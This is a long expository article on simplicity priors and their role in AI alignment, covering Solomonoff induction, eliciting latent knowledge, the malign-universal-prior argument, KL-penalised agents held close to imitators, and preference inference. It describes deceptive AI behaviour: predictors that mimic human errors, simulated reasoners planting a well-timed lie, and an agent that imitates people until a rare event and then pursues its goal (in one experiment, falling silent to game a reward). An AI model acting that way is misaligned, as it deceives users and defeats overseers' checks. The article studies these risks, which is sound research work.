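# Simplicity priors over models of people and the world, and the consistency checks added to them

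## What a simplicity prior is and how data update it

A simplicity prior is a probability distribution over programs, or over the parameter settings of a model, that gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. It is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest theory that fits the observations. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out its most general form in the early 1960s, and statisticians and machine learning researchers have used narrower forms since. A learner needs some preference among rules, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples.

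Developers often train models on questions that humans have answered. Such a model has to represent what the questions are about, and it may also learn to represent the people who answered them. It can then match the training answers either by reporting what is going on or by predicting what the person would write. Prediction may take fewer bits to specify, in which case a simplicity prior favours it. But it gives wrong answers wherever people are mistaken. Some proposed remedies add a consistency requirement, which is a condition on the model's answers that someone can test without knowing the right ones. Whether these remedies work depends on how many bits it takes to specify each part of a model, so those bits have to be counted first.

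### Programs, lengths and weights

A generative model can be written as a program that produces observations when it runs, or that assigns a probability to each observation given the earlier ones. Two examples are "print yes forever" and "toss a fair coin and print yes or no". The description length l of a program is the number of bits needed to write it in some fixed language. A simplicity prior gives the program the weight 2^(−l), so one extra bit halves the weight and ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI system that explains data instead of pursuing goals, and puts a prior of this form over the system's theories.

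Probabilities must add up to 1, but these weights can add up to more. There are 2^n bit strings of length n, each with weight 2^(−n), so the weights for any one length sum to 1 and the weights for all lengths sum to infinity. A prefix-free code, in which no valid program is the beginning of another, prevents this. If a computer is fed fair coin tosses, one bit at a time, until the bits spell a valid program, the chance that they spell a particular program of length l is 2^(−l). Since no program begins another, a run of tosses can spell at most one of them, so the chances cannot sum to more than 1, a result called Kraft's inequality. If the total is less than 1, dividing every weight by the total makes them sum to 1 without changing their ratios.

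### A small update, worked through

Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution over programs given the data. Each program's posterior weight is its prior weight times the probability it assigned to the data, divided by the sum of these products over all programs.

Suppose a labeller answers a series of yes-or-no questions, and we consider only three programs as models of the labeller. A 3-bit program tosses a fair coin for each answer. A 4-bit program always prints yes. An 8-bit program alternates, starting with yes. The labeller's answers are yes, no, yes, no, and so on.

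| Answers seen | Fair coin (3 bits) | Always yes (4 bits) | Alternating (8 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.3% | 32.7% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 48.5% | 48.5% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 88.9% | 0% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| 6 | 33.3% | 0% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 0% | 97.0% |

The first "no" permanently eliminates the always-yes program, which gave that answer probability zero. No sequence of answers can eliminate the fair coin, but it gives each answer only probability 1/2, so it loses one bit per answer relative to the alternating program. The alternating program starts five bits behind the fair coin, draws level at the fifth answer and leads from the sixth.

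In general, a program that is k bits longer than another becomes more probable than the shorter one once it has assigned the data more than 2^k times as much probability. If the two programs assign the same probability to every observation, no amount of data changes the ratio of their posterior probabilities. This causes most of the difficulty with human answers.

### The universal prior

Three programs make a toy. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, took in all the programs of a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a universal one can imitate any other once it has a description of it. The universal prior gives a string x the probability

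M(x) = sum of 2^(−l(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where programs that only pad a shorter one with unused bits do not count. In terms of coin tosses, M(x) is the chance that the machine, fed random bits, prints something that starts with x. The prediction that the symbol a comes next is M(xa)/M(x). The 1964 paper was exploratory and offered few rigorous results.

The main theorem came in 1978, when Solomonoff proved a limit on the total prediction error. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) presents this theorem as the source of M's importance. The argument is short in the notation of Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. Let μ be the process that really generates the data, and K(μ) the length of the shortest program for it. The predictor is a weighted average of all computable processes,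 and μ is one of them, with a weight of at least 2^(−K(μ)). So the average gives any data at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. Take logarithms, and the predictor loses at most K(μ) bits to the true process over the whole sequence, in expectation. The squared error of each prediction is at most ln 2 times the bits lost on it, which gives

total expected squared error ≤ K(μ) × ln 2,

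however long the sequence runs. (For M itself, a constant comes on top.) If the true process takes 1,000 bits to write down, the total is at most about 693. A fifty-fifty guess about a symbol that was in fact certain counts 1/2, so the predictor can make fewer than 1,400 such guesses in the whole infinite future.

The theorem limits the total error but not when errors occur, and it holds only for the exact predictor. Li and Teng found that for a learned predictor whose average loss is η bits worse than the ideal, the limit for a process μ grows to the order of K(μ) + η × 2^K(μ). If K(μ) is 30 bits and η is 0.001 bits, the second term is about a million. Their construction takes an opening stretch of data that is certain under μ but has a tiny probability q under the ideal predictor, and replaces the next N predictions with coin flips. Each replacement adds at most q bits to the average loss,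 so η bits of added loss are enough to ruin about η/q predictions. Averaged over all processes in proportion to their prior weight, though, the extra error is only of order η, so a learner can score very well overall and still do badly in rare, complicated situations.

The choice of machine matters too. To run programs written for machine V on machine U, put an interpreter in front of them, a fixed program of c bits that makes U behave like V. Then

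K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every string x,

with the same c throughout, and the same argument works in the other direction with its own constant. For very long strings the constant hardly matters. But it can be large, and for any string at all one can design a machine that prints that string from a one-bit program. The usual reply is to admit only "natural" machines, with short interpreters between them, though nobody has a generally accepted definition of natural. This bears directly on arguments about models of people, which often turn on differences of some thousands of bits. Such a difference means little if a change of programming language could reverse it. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and leave it open.

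Nobody can compute the universal prior, either. Computing M(x) exactly would require knowing, for every program, whether its output ever begins with x, and no general procedure can determine that for programs that may run forever. One can run all programs in parallel and add each one's weight when it prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but there is no way to know how large the remaining gap is. In a 2009 abstract, collected in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff held that the prior's incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". That may be right for approximations, but Li and Teng's result gives a reason to ask how close the approximation is, and on which inputs.

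### Stand-ins that people can use

Minimum description length, a principle that the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, keeps the counting of bits and drops the demand for all programs. The statistician fixes a manageable code for hypotheses and picks the hypothesis H with the smallest sum

bits to describe H + bits to describe the data with the help of H.

The second term is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability H assigns to the data, so the rule amounts to applying Bayes' rule in logarithms and choosing the most probable hypothesis. In the table above, after six answers, the total is 3 + 6 = 9 bits for the fair coin and 8 + 0 = 8 bits for the alternating program.

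Neural networks have real-valued weights in place of program text, and the commonest prior over them is a Gaussian, a bell curve around zero for each weight. With standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the posterior becomes

−ln posterior = −ln P(data | weights) + (sum of squared weights)/(2σ²) + constant.

The first term on the right is the ordinary training loss, summed over the examples. The second is the standard L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the network's squared weights. Training with an L2 penalty therefore means looking for the peak of a posterior under a Gaussian prior, and a stronger penalty corresponds to a narrower prior. With σ = 1, moving one weight from 0 to 2 increases the penalty by 2 natural-log units, or about 2.9 bits.

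This is a simplicity prior only in a loose sense. Networks with small weights tend to compute smoother functions, but the sum of squared weights does not measure program length, and only experiments can show which functions networks tend to learn.

### Draw, test, redraw

One can also define a prior by a procedure called rejection sampling, which draws a program from a starting prior P, tests it, and draws again if it fails. Let a be the fraction of draws that pass. A program p that passes is returned on the first draw with probability P(p), on the second with probability (1 − a)P(p), because the first draw must have failed, and so on. These probabilities sum to P(p)/a, which is the conditional probability of p given that the test is passed. Redrawing until a program passes therefore gives the same distribution as conditioning P on passing the test.

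Suppose the test admits only programs that never toss coins. This excludes the fair coin and leaves 17/49 of the prior weight. The always-yes program rises from 33% to 94% and the alternating one from 2% to 6%. The negative log probability of each falls by log₂(49/17), about 1.5 bits. The odds between them are still 16 to 1, because a test on whole programs multiplies the probability of every program that passes by the same factor. The two-stage prior of 2021 avoids this by redrawing only one part of a model, so the probabilities of different first parts can rise by different amounts.

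Bayes' rule also fits this pattern, since it is equivalent to drawing a program, running it, and keeping it only if its output matches the data. This procedure is far too slow to use in practice. The expected number of draws is 1/a, where a is the probability that a draw passes the test, and a test that saves 1,000 bits passes one draw in 2^1,000. Theorists use the procedure to define the distribution they want and rely on some other algorithm to approximate it.

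A posterior can also be used in different ways. A system can take the single most probable program, sample a program in proportion to its posterior weight, or average the predictions of all the programs using those weights. After four answers in the table, the most probable program is the fair coin, which gives the next "yes" a probability of 1/2. A sampler picks the alternating program one time in three. The average gives "yes" a probability of 2/3. Bengio and colleagues argue that averaging is safer. If two theories explain the data equally well and one predicts that an action will do harm, they argue, the system should report the chance of harm rather than settle on one theory arbitrarily. Averaging helps most when the rival programs have similar posterior weights. If one program is 20 bits shorter than another and both fit the data equally well, the longer one gets about a millionth of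 the shorter one's weight, and all three methods give practically the same result.

### Two ways of answering the same questions

Suppose a company trains a model on photographs of rooms. A labeller answers questions about each photograph, such as "How many chairs are in this room?", and training adjusts the model until its answers match the labeller's. A good enough model will contain a world model, the part that represents what is happening in the room. The world model may also represent the labeller, including what a person looks at and what they miss. In one room, three chairs stand around a table and a fourth stands behind a curtain, with the tip of one leg showing. The labeller overlooks the fourth chair and writes "three". The world model represents four chairs, based on the leg and a shadow, and also represents a labeller who will count three.

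A direct translator puts into words what the world model represents, so it answers four, while a human simulator predicts what the person would say, so it answers three. The terms come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses the example of an AI system guarding a diamond whose owner can watch the room only through a camera.

If the training set holds only rooms where the labeller counted correctly, both ways of answering give the labels the same probability, so the update leaves the prior ratio unchanged. A direct translator that needs 20 more bits is a million times less probable, whether the training set has ten photographs or ten million. If the training set also includes the room with the hidden chair, labelled "three", a direct translator that gave "three" a probability of one in a thousand loses another ten bits. Solomonoff's error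 bound doesn't prevent this. The labeller, oversights included, is the process that generates the labels, so the bound implies that the predictor will learn to say "three".

Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, gave one reason the human simulator might be shorter than the honest version. He wrote both as short programs that share a world model and a deduction step and differ only in the last function. The human simulator treats the question as a string of characters and looks up what the human would reply. The honest version has to translate between the model's internal statements and natural language, which takes a great many details to specify. Christiano (2021), in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, added that a model whose main task requires predicting people already has what it needs to imitate them. However,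 a world model with people in it must already hold a good deal of information about language, and the honest version might reuse that. Hubinger thought it quite plausible that this closes the gap in length, but assumed a gap anyway to study the hard case.

More feedback of the same kind does not solve the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest agent, even when all the feedback is correct. The theorem covers strategies that have no preference between agents who perform optimally under every change of circumstances. A simplicity prior can choose between such agents because it favours simpler ones, but it may well choose a dishonest one, which is the reason for trying to change the prior.

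The names vary by source. Christiano wrote of an "intended policy" and an "instrumental policy", and others speak of intended and instrumental models. Hubinger calls them f+, the "honest embedding", and f−, the "mimicry embedding". Friedl and colleagues contrast an honest agent with an evaluation simulator. The differences are small, though an evaluation simulator predicts whatever process does the grading, which need not be one person.

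A consistency requirement is meant to separate a human simulator from a direct translator without using the correct answers. Suppose a second camera, on the far side of the curtain, shows all four chairs. A labeller would write "three" for the first photograph and "four" for the second, and so would a human simulator. A direct translator whose world model has the room right would answer "four" both times. Anyone can see that three and four conflict without knowing how many chairs there are. But a simulator of a labeller who misses a chair from both angles passes this test, and so does a model that answers "none" to every question about chairs, so the requirement has to be combined with labelled data. Developers can demand consistency on the training photographs only, or on every photograph that could exist. They can't check every possible photograph individually, so the stricter demand needs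 some way of searching for failures.

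## Predicting a person with the universal prior

Suppose a labeller has answered questions for years, and the universal prior has to predict the next answer from the complete record. Some programs that reproduce this record describe the labeller. Others simulate an entire world and output what happens at one place in it, without containing a description of any person.

### A model of the person, or a world with an address

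A direct model lists facts about the labeller, such as vocabulary, eyesight and the kinds of chair this person tends to miss. Call its length D bits. A world-plus-address program uses L bits for laws of physics and starting conditions, and the labeller comes into existence as the simulation runs. It also needs an address of A bits, which gives the location of the labeller's keyboard and a rule for turning physical events there into letters. The world program is the shorter one when

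L + A < D.

The coordinates need only about 416 bits, enough to pick out any cubic micrometre of the observable universe (there are about 4 × 10^98) at any nanosecond of its history (about 4 × 10^26). The reading rule probably needs more, because the keyboard moves with the Earth and the rule has to distinguish a keystroke from everything else that atoms do. If we guess 7,600 bits for the rule and 2,000 for the physics, the total is about 10,000. The table compares the world program with two direct models, also using invented numbers. Losses are relative to the world program, which predicts perfectly here because its world is deterministic.

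| Program | Length in bits | Bits lost per answer | Total after 1,000 answers | Total after 1 million answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude model of the person | 5,000 | 0.5 | 5,500 | 505,000 |
| Detailed model of the person | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1,000,010 | 1,010,000 |
| World plus address | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The crude model leads for the first 10,000 answers and the world program leads after that, so the detailed model never leads. But if the world program took 8 million bits, the detailed model would pass the crude one after about two million answers and stay ahead of the world program until the 700 millionth. Chance events also reduce the world program's advantage over the detailed model, because the program must then include the outcomes of the events that shaped this labeller.

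Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, listed four ways to predict what a person types: simulate the person's surroundings, the Earth, our universe from its beginning, or a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. The universal prior ignores running time, so the larger simulation can easily be the shorter program. Xu thought our whole universe might take fewer bits to specify than the Earth alone, because it started out simpler, though locating the person within it would still take many bits. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, similarly argued that a capable language model has to represent the world and not just one author, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They expected the model to represent distant things coarsely.

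None of this makes the answers truthful. The world program is a human simulator because its address points at the keystrokes. The simulated world also contains the chair behind the curtain, but a rule for counting chairs would have to recognise a chair in any arrangement of atoms, which looks harder to specify than the address of one keyboard.

### Reasoners inside simple worlds

Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, that the shortest program might run through somebody else's world. The argument goes like this:

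1. A very short program can simulate a lawful universe. Over a long enough run, some of these universes produce intelligent beings with goals, who spread.
2. A slightly longer program also reads a string of symbols out of such a universe, at some easily described place.
3. The beings discover that their physics is simple. They conclude that whatever they do at easily described places affects the predictions of anyone who uses the universal prior.
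4. They look for worlds where someone is using that prior to make an important decision, work out what data this user has seen, and write the same data at those places.
5. Their program now fits the user's data and keeps its weight. At the decisive moment they write a false continuation, chosen to make the user do what they want.

Christiano thought programs of this kind probably make up the largest part of the prior wherever an important decision depends on it.

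Xu used a made-up programming language to show why an indirect program can be shorter than a direct one. In this language, the programmer has to type every letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost anything is then a single clumsy command that passes ordinary Python code to a Python interpreter, which bypasses any safety feature of the new language. Xu also counted bytes for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The rules take between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. With 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for the reading rule, Xu reached a total of about 16 bytes, and gave 10 to 1,000 as a reasonable range. The 8 bytes are a guess that isn't based on an actual pattern. Xu guessed that the data identifying an important decision would take at least a million bytes.

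A program for a simple universe still needs extra bits to single out our labeller, because the universe's inhabitants have many possible targets. Suppose the universe and its output channel take 1,000 bits, one civilisation in a thousand takes up the project (10 bits), and it spreads its effort over 2^40 decisions (40 bits). The total is 1,050 bits, against 10,000 for the honest world program. The difference comes from the bits needed to locate the labeller. The honest program has to specify one keyboard among all the places in a universe, including dust clouds and the insides of stars. The inhabitants choose only among decisions worth influencing, and the program needs no extra code for that choice because they make it themselves. The advantage would disappear if they had about 2^9,000 such decisions to cover, and nobody knows whether the real number is closer to that or to 2^40.

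Xu argued that a program which predicts well and later lies need not be longer than one which only predicts well, because nobody has to write the lie into the program. Its inhabitants arrive at the lie by reasoning. Solomonoff's error bound also allows a single well-timed lie.

Michael Cohen (2021), in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, disputed the third step. He argued that nothing in a simulated world depends on what the program prints, so the inhabitants have no evidence about which events it prints. In his example, a machine has 80 output instructions with three possibilities each. That gives 3^80 combinations, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which the inhabitants can't reduce by being intelligent. Christiano answered that the inhabitants only have to be easier to read than an ordinary camera or keyboard, which nobody designed to be read from outside its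 universe. That is much easier than knowing the output channel, because they can write their message in many conspicuous places at once and ignore the output rules they can't affect. His answer seems right on this point, but it doesn't address Cohen's other doubt, that beings who never learn whether any of this works may not think it worth the effort.

Another objection concerns whether the beings could know that anyone is consulting them. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out that the universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computable world can't simulate anyone who uses it. They can simulate people who use a practical substitute, but those people want answers soon and would favour fast programs over one that has to simulate whole galaxies first. So the only prior the beings can influence is one they can't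 study. A commenter replied that manipulation needs much less than a full simulation, since one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will win its trust without building a copy of the government. This reply works for guessing what a user trusts, but is less convincing for step 4, where the beings have to reproduce the user's data exactly.

How much a penalty on running time helps depends on its size. The speed prior that Xu discusses penalizes a program by the logarithm of its number of steps. The penalty for a simulation of 10^120 steps is then about 400 bits, which would hardly change the table above. Exact simulation of quantum physics on an ordinary computer may need exponentially more steps, and the penalty would then effectively rule it out. A hard time limit would also exclude worlds that need so many steps, including our own.

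Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, partly accepts the argument after earlier rejecting it. The universal prior doesn't assume, as people do, that the predictor is a device inside the world it predicts. An honest program has to use bits to specify this, while the simulators' program needs almost none because the simulators only care about decision makers. Wyeth quotes a calculation by Wei Dai in which both worlds have the same laws and differ only in starting conditions and address. If the simulators run a trillion copies of our world, any copy will do, which alone gives their hypothesis a 40-bit advantage. Even so, Wyeth guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. The simulators' world has to be simple, produce life fairly early, have spare computing power and contain beings who care about other universes. Easily described moments for an intervention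 also become rarer over time, so the simulators' hypothesis loses weight as data accumulate without one.

Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the universal prior is a distraction, because any sufficiently clever oracle might decide that it is probably in a simulation and predict whatever the simulators would show it. Matolcsi attributes the mistake partly to asking for probabilities alone. A decision matters far more if the world is real than if it is a brief simulation, so the user should weight each possibility by what is at stake in it. The user can't do this if the oracle has already combined the possibilities into a single number.

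The bit counts on both sides of this debate are guesses, so I put little weight on Christiano's conclusion that the manipulators dominate. The fifth step is better supported, because a perfect record on past answers doesn't constrain the next important one. Hubinger and colleagues raise a more ordinary version of the problem that doesn't involve other universes. They worry that a model trained to predict human text may instead predict text by AI systems, without its users noticing. A request for an article dated ten years ahead could easily produce what an AI author, possibly a deceptive one, would write. They propose choosing prompts that make a human author more likely.

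### An agent held close to an imitator

A program with a prior weight of 2^(−200) hardly affects an ordinary prediction. It can matter a great deal if something is searching for it. Developers often train a language model to predict human text and then train it further by reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever earns a high score. To prevent bizarre results, they penalise the agent for departing from the original model. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, the average of

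log₂(agent's probability for its actions / original model's probability for them)

over what the agent does. If the original model gives an action one chance in 1,000 and the agent always takes it, the penalty is about 10 bits.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied this penalty when the original model is a Bayesian imitator of trusted people, built on the universal prior. Training makes the imitator assign probability to whatever the people do, but safety requires that the agent do nothing the people wouldn't. If the imitator gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to an action that none of the people would ever choose, an agent that copies the imitator exactly has a penalty of zero, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

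Their main theorem covers an agent with some goal U and any event E that has never happened before. Once E occurs, there is a policy that scores higher than v, where v can be any value below the best achievable, and whose divergence from the imitator over the rest of its life is less than

K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d bits.

K is again the length of the shortest program, ξ is the probability that the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a small constant. Since v can vary a little, a rounded value of v × ξ is enough.

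The proof pairs every program in the imitator's mixture with a modified copy that behaves like the original until E happens, then pursues U as well as it can. The extra code takes at most the number of bits in the formula, for example 200. Before E, each copy makes the same predictions as its original, so human data can't distinguish them. When E happens, the copies still hold at least 2^(−200) of the total weight, so the imitator gives the goal-seeking behaviour at least 2^(−200) times the probability the agent gives it. The agent incurs the 200-bit penalty only once, however long it acts, which averages 0.002 bits per action over 100,000 actions.

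This is why behaviour that no person would show can incur only a small penalty. The penalty depends on how many bits describe the behaviour, and a short rule such as "from now on, say nothing" needs very few. Human data are evidence against the rule only in situations like those the people faced. More data help very slowly, because there is always another simple event that hasn't happened yet, such as reaching step 10^12. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. An agent that can wait can imitate people until such an event and incur the whole permitted penalty afterwards. The claim that high scores are harmful is a separate assumption, which holds if, for example, the surest way to a high score is to seize control of the scoring.

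In the experiment, an agent played a teacher in a text conversation. The open-weight language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the imitator. The reward was a second model's score, from 0 to 1, of how positive each student reply sounded. The agent had an allowance of 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) for a conversation of 256 tokens, or word fragments. It learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5. After a few silent turns, Mixtral assigned a higher probability to further silence, so the agent used most of its allowance at the start. With 20 nats, it also dropped the blank lines between turns to fit in more replies.

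An allowance of 10 nats permits behaviour to which the imitator assigns a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." GPT-3.5-turbo, used as the judge, rated the original model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent's in 89%. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation and kept the allowance fixed, the share of silent turns did not fall, and with 20 nats it rose. The total allowance is therefore a better guide to the agent's behaviour than the average per token. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into a simple pattern with a small allowance. It does not test whether high-scoring policies are simple in general, because silence would be simple whatever reward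 it earned.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps all programs whose posterior weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of the programs ranked at or above them, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these programs gives it. If three programs give an action 20%, 10% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The imitator's probabilities then usually sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it asks a person for help. If the true model of the person is among the programs kept, the imitator gives no action more probability than the person would, so an agent within its allowance of the imitator is within the same allowance of the person. When E occurs, the original programs and their modified copies disagree, and the agent asks for help. The cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum, so these requests become rare in the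 long run.

The guarantee fails with probability at most δ if α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true model. For a person who takes 10,000 bits to describe, α must be below 2^(−10,000), which means keeping an astronomical number of programs, and nobody has a practical way to do this. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might be a step towards it, but they are reluctant to rely on such a collection where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

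## Inferring a person's preferences from behaviour

An assistant that imitates a labeller perfectly will repeat the labeller's mistakes, such as overlooking the chair behind the curtain. It could instead work out what the labeller wants, presumably a correct count, and pursue that. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes its largest published use, a model of travellers' route preferences for Google Maps. The model has 360 million parameters, was trained on 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust also explain why economists need to know people's preferences as well as their past choices. Denmark had rarely changed its high tax on new cars, so past data couldn't show what a cut would do, but a model of buyers' preferences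 could forecast it.

Methods for inferring preferences from behaviour usually assume that people choose well apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, so a realistic model has to infer those along with the preferences.

### Many explanations for the same answers

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split the model of a person into two parts. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which fixes what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. To isolate the problem, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer can't help.

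Suppose room A has three chairs in plain view, and room B has three in plain view and a fourth behind a curtain. The labeller can write "three" or "four" for each room, and writes "three" for both. Every pair in this table is consistent with those labels.

| Reward function | Planner | Best answers under this reward (room A, room B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the true number, 0 otherwise | Picks the best answer, but overlooks hidden chairs | three, four |
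| 1 for "three", 0 for "four" | Picks the best answer | three, three |
| −1 for "three", 0 for "four" | Picks the worst answer | four, four |
| −1 for the true number, 0 otherwise | Picks the worst answer, but overlooks hidden chairs | four, three |
| 0 for everything | Writes "three" regardless | any |

Most people would choose the first row. But an assistant that maximised one of these rewards could give any of the four combinations of answers, depending on the row.

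More generally, any reward function fits any policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it. So whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function that fits the evidence and under which the assistant's shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

### The simplicity theorem

A simplicity prior might be expected to remove the silly explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some of them are among the simplest available. Their three degenerate pairs correspond to the second, third and fifth rows: a perfect planner with a reward for doing whatever the person does, a perfect anti-planner with that reward negated, and a fixed policy with no reward at all. The proof is short:

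1. Take the shortest pair that fits the person. Running its planner on its reward gives the policy π, and the instruction to do so takes few bits.
2. A few more bits turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. For example, "give 1 to the action π takes and 0 to all others" defines the reward in the second row.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest pair, where c is the length of this extra code.

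If the shortest pair is a million bits long and c is 100, no degenerate pair is longer than 1,000,100 bits. Negating both parts of any pair also changes its length by at most c bits, so the pairs in the first and fourth rows are about equally simple, although their rewards are opposites. A penalty on running time doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs either, since the fixed policy runs about as fast as the person's policy. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner also fails, because a degenerate pair can have nearly all of its complexity in the other part.

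Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair is longer than these, but the theorem doesn't establish this. They give several supporting arguments. A reasonable pair must state the size of every bias, including why an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate more than the price they will pay for wine. Judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person, so choosing a particular pair seems to require information that the behaviour doesn't contain. People have also thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple recipe for it.

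These arguments show that the reasonable pair is complicated, but the behaviour is complicated too. The shortest way to generate that behaviour may be to start from the person's wants and biases. The degenerate pairs would then be the reasonable pair plus some extra code, and if that code takes 20 bits, the prior favours the reasonable pair by a million to one. The argument would also seem to count against using simplicity in physics. Replacing "laws and starting conditions" with "an empty start, and a law that this exact history happens" adds a few bits, yet physicists still find simplicity useful.

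This objection exposes a gap in the argument, but it doesn't make a simplicity prior safe to rely on. In physics, short laws compress a huge number of observations, but nobody has shown that the shortest description of a brain contains a separate part that corresponds to what the person wants. Even if it did, the negated pair would differ in length by only a few bits, and which of the two is shorter might depend on the programming language.

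The choice of language could matter more than that. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people understand each other through something like a specialised programming language with "wants", "knows" and "thinks" built in, and uses an existing language of this kind, memo, as its example. A reasonable account of a person could be much shorter in such a language, but whoever designs the language has already made assumptions about minds. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly explain people's ability to read one another's motives by assumptions that people share and didn't learn from observation.

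### Looking at evolution or inside the brain

One reply is that evolution supplies the missing information. Many biases might be sensible shortcuts for a creature with limited computing power in our ancestors' environment. If so, we could infer what planner to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this looks extremely hard to do in practice. The approach also assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's goals, which they aren't.

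A better model of the brain is more promising, because two planners that produce the same behaviour can work differently inside. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is *below* one half, because she wants to flatter him by losing. The code shows which Alice wants money, but only if the variable named "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning, and variables in a brain have no labels. A direct translator has to solve the same problem when it puts a world model into words.

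*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples, such as "this is a bias", teach an algorithm roughly what a preference is, and it then learns the rest from psychology papers and novels. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for this. The algorithm treats a psychology paper as one more piece of human behaviour to predict, and learns nothing from it about which actions were mistakes. Armstrong doesn't settle which scenario is more likely.

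### Assumptions that restore an answer

We can calculate the effect of an assumption using room B alone. Suppose the labeller is equally likely to prefer writing "three" or "four". There are four possible planners: pick the preferred answer, pick the other one, always write "three", or always write "four". Of the eight pairs of planner and preference, four produce the answer "three", and the labeller prefers "three" in two of those. If all planners are equally likely, the answer therefore gives no information about the preference. If we instead give 80% to the planner that picks the preferred answer, 5% to its opposite and 7.5% to each fixed one, the probability that the labeller prefers "three" rises from 50% to 87.5%. We have to assume the 80%, because we can't learn it from the labeller's answers. In room B the assumption leads to the wrong conclusion, because the labeller wrote "three"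 by mistake.

Some ambiguity remains even if the person really is rational apart from random slips, but it is much milder. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out what behaviour leaves open. For any bounded function Φ of the situation, one can add

Φ(current situation) − β × (expected Φ of the next situation)

to the reward without changing the behaviour, where β is the discount on future rewards. Over a whole plan these terms cancel except for the first, which the person can't influence. An assistant that maximises any of these rewards in the same environment will therefore behave well.

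A bias can help an observer who knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever the rewards are, while an optimist risks the hole to head for the larger reward, which shows the observer where that reward is. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) instead assumes that the reward stays the same when the robot asks for extra demonstrations in which the person attends to particular features, and that only the person's attention changes.

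In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, so they used one neural network as the planner for all of them. Shah told the podcast host Daniel Filan that this works as a kind of simplicity prior over planners, since neural networks tend to learn simple functions. It is also a consistency requirement, because researchers can test whether a single planner fits many tasks without knowing the true rewards. But negating both the planner and the rewards gives a pair that also passes this test in every task, so Shah and colleagues needed a second assumption. In one version, they gave the learner the true rewards for some of the tasks. In the other, they assumed that the person is close to optimal, and trained the network to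 plan optimally before showing it any of the person's behaviour.

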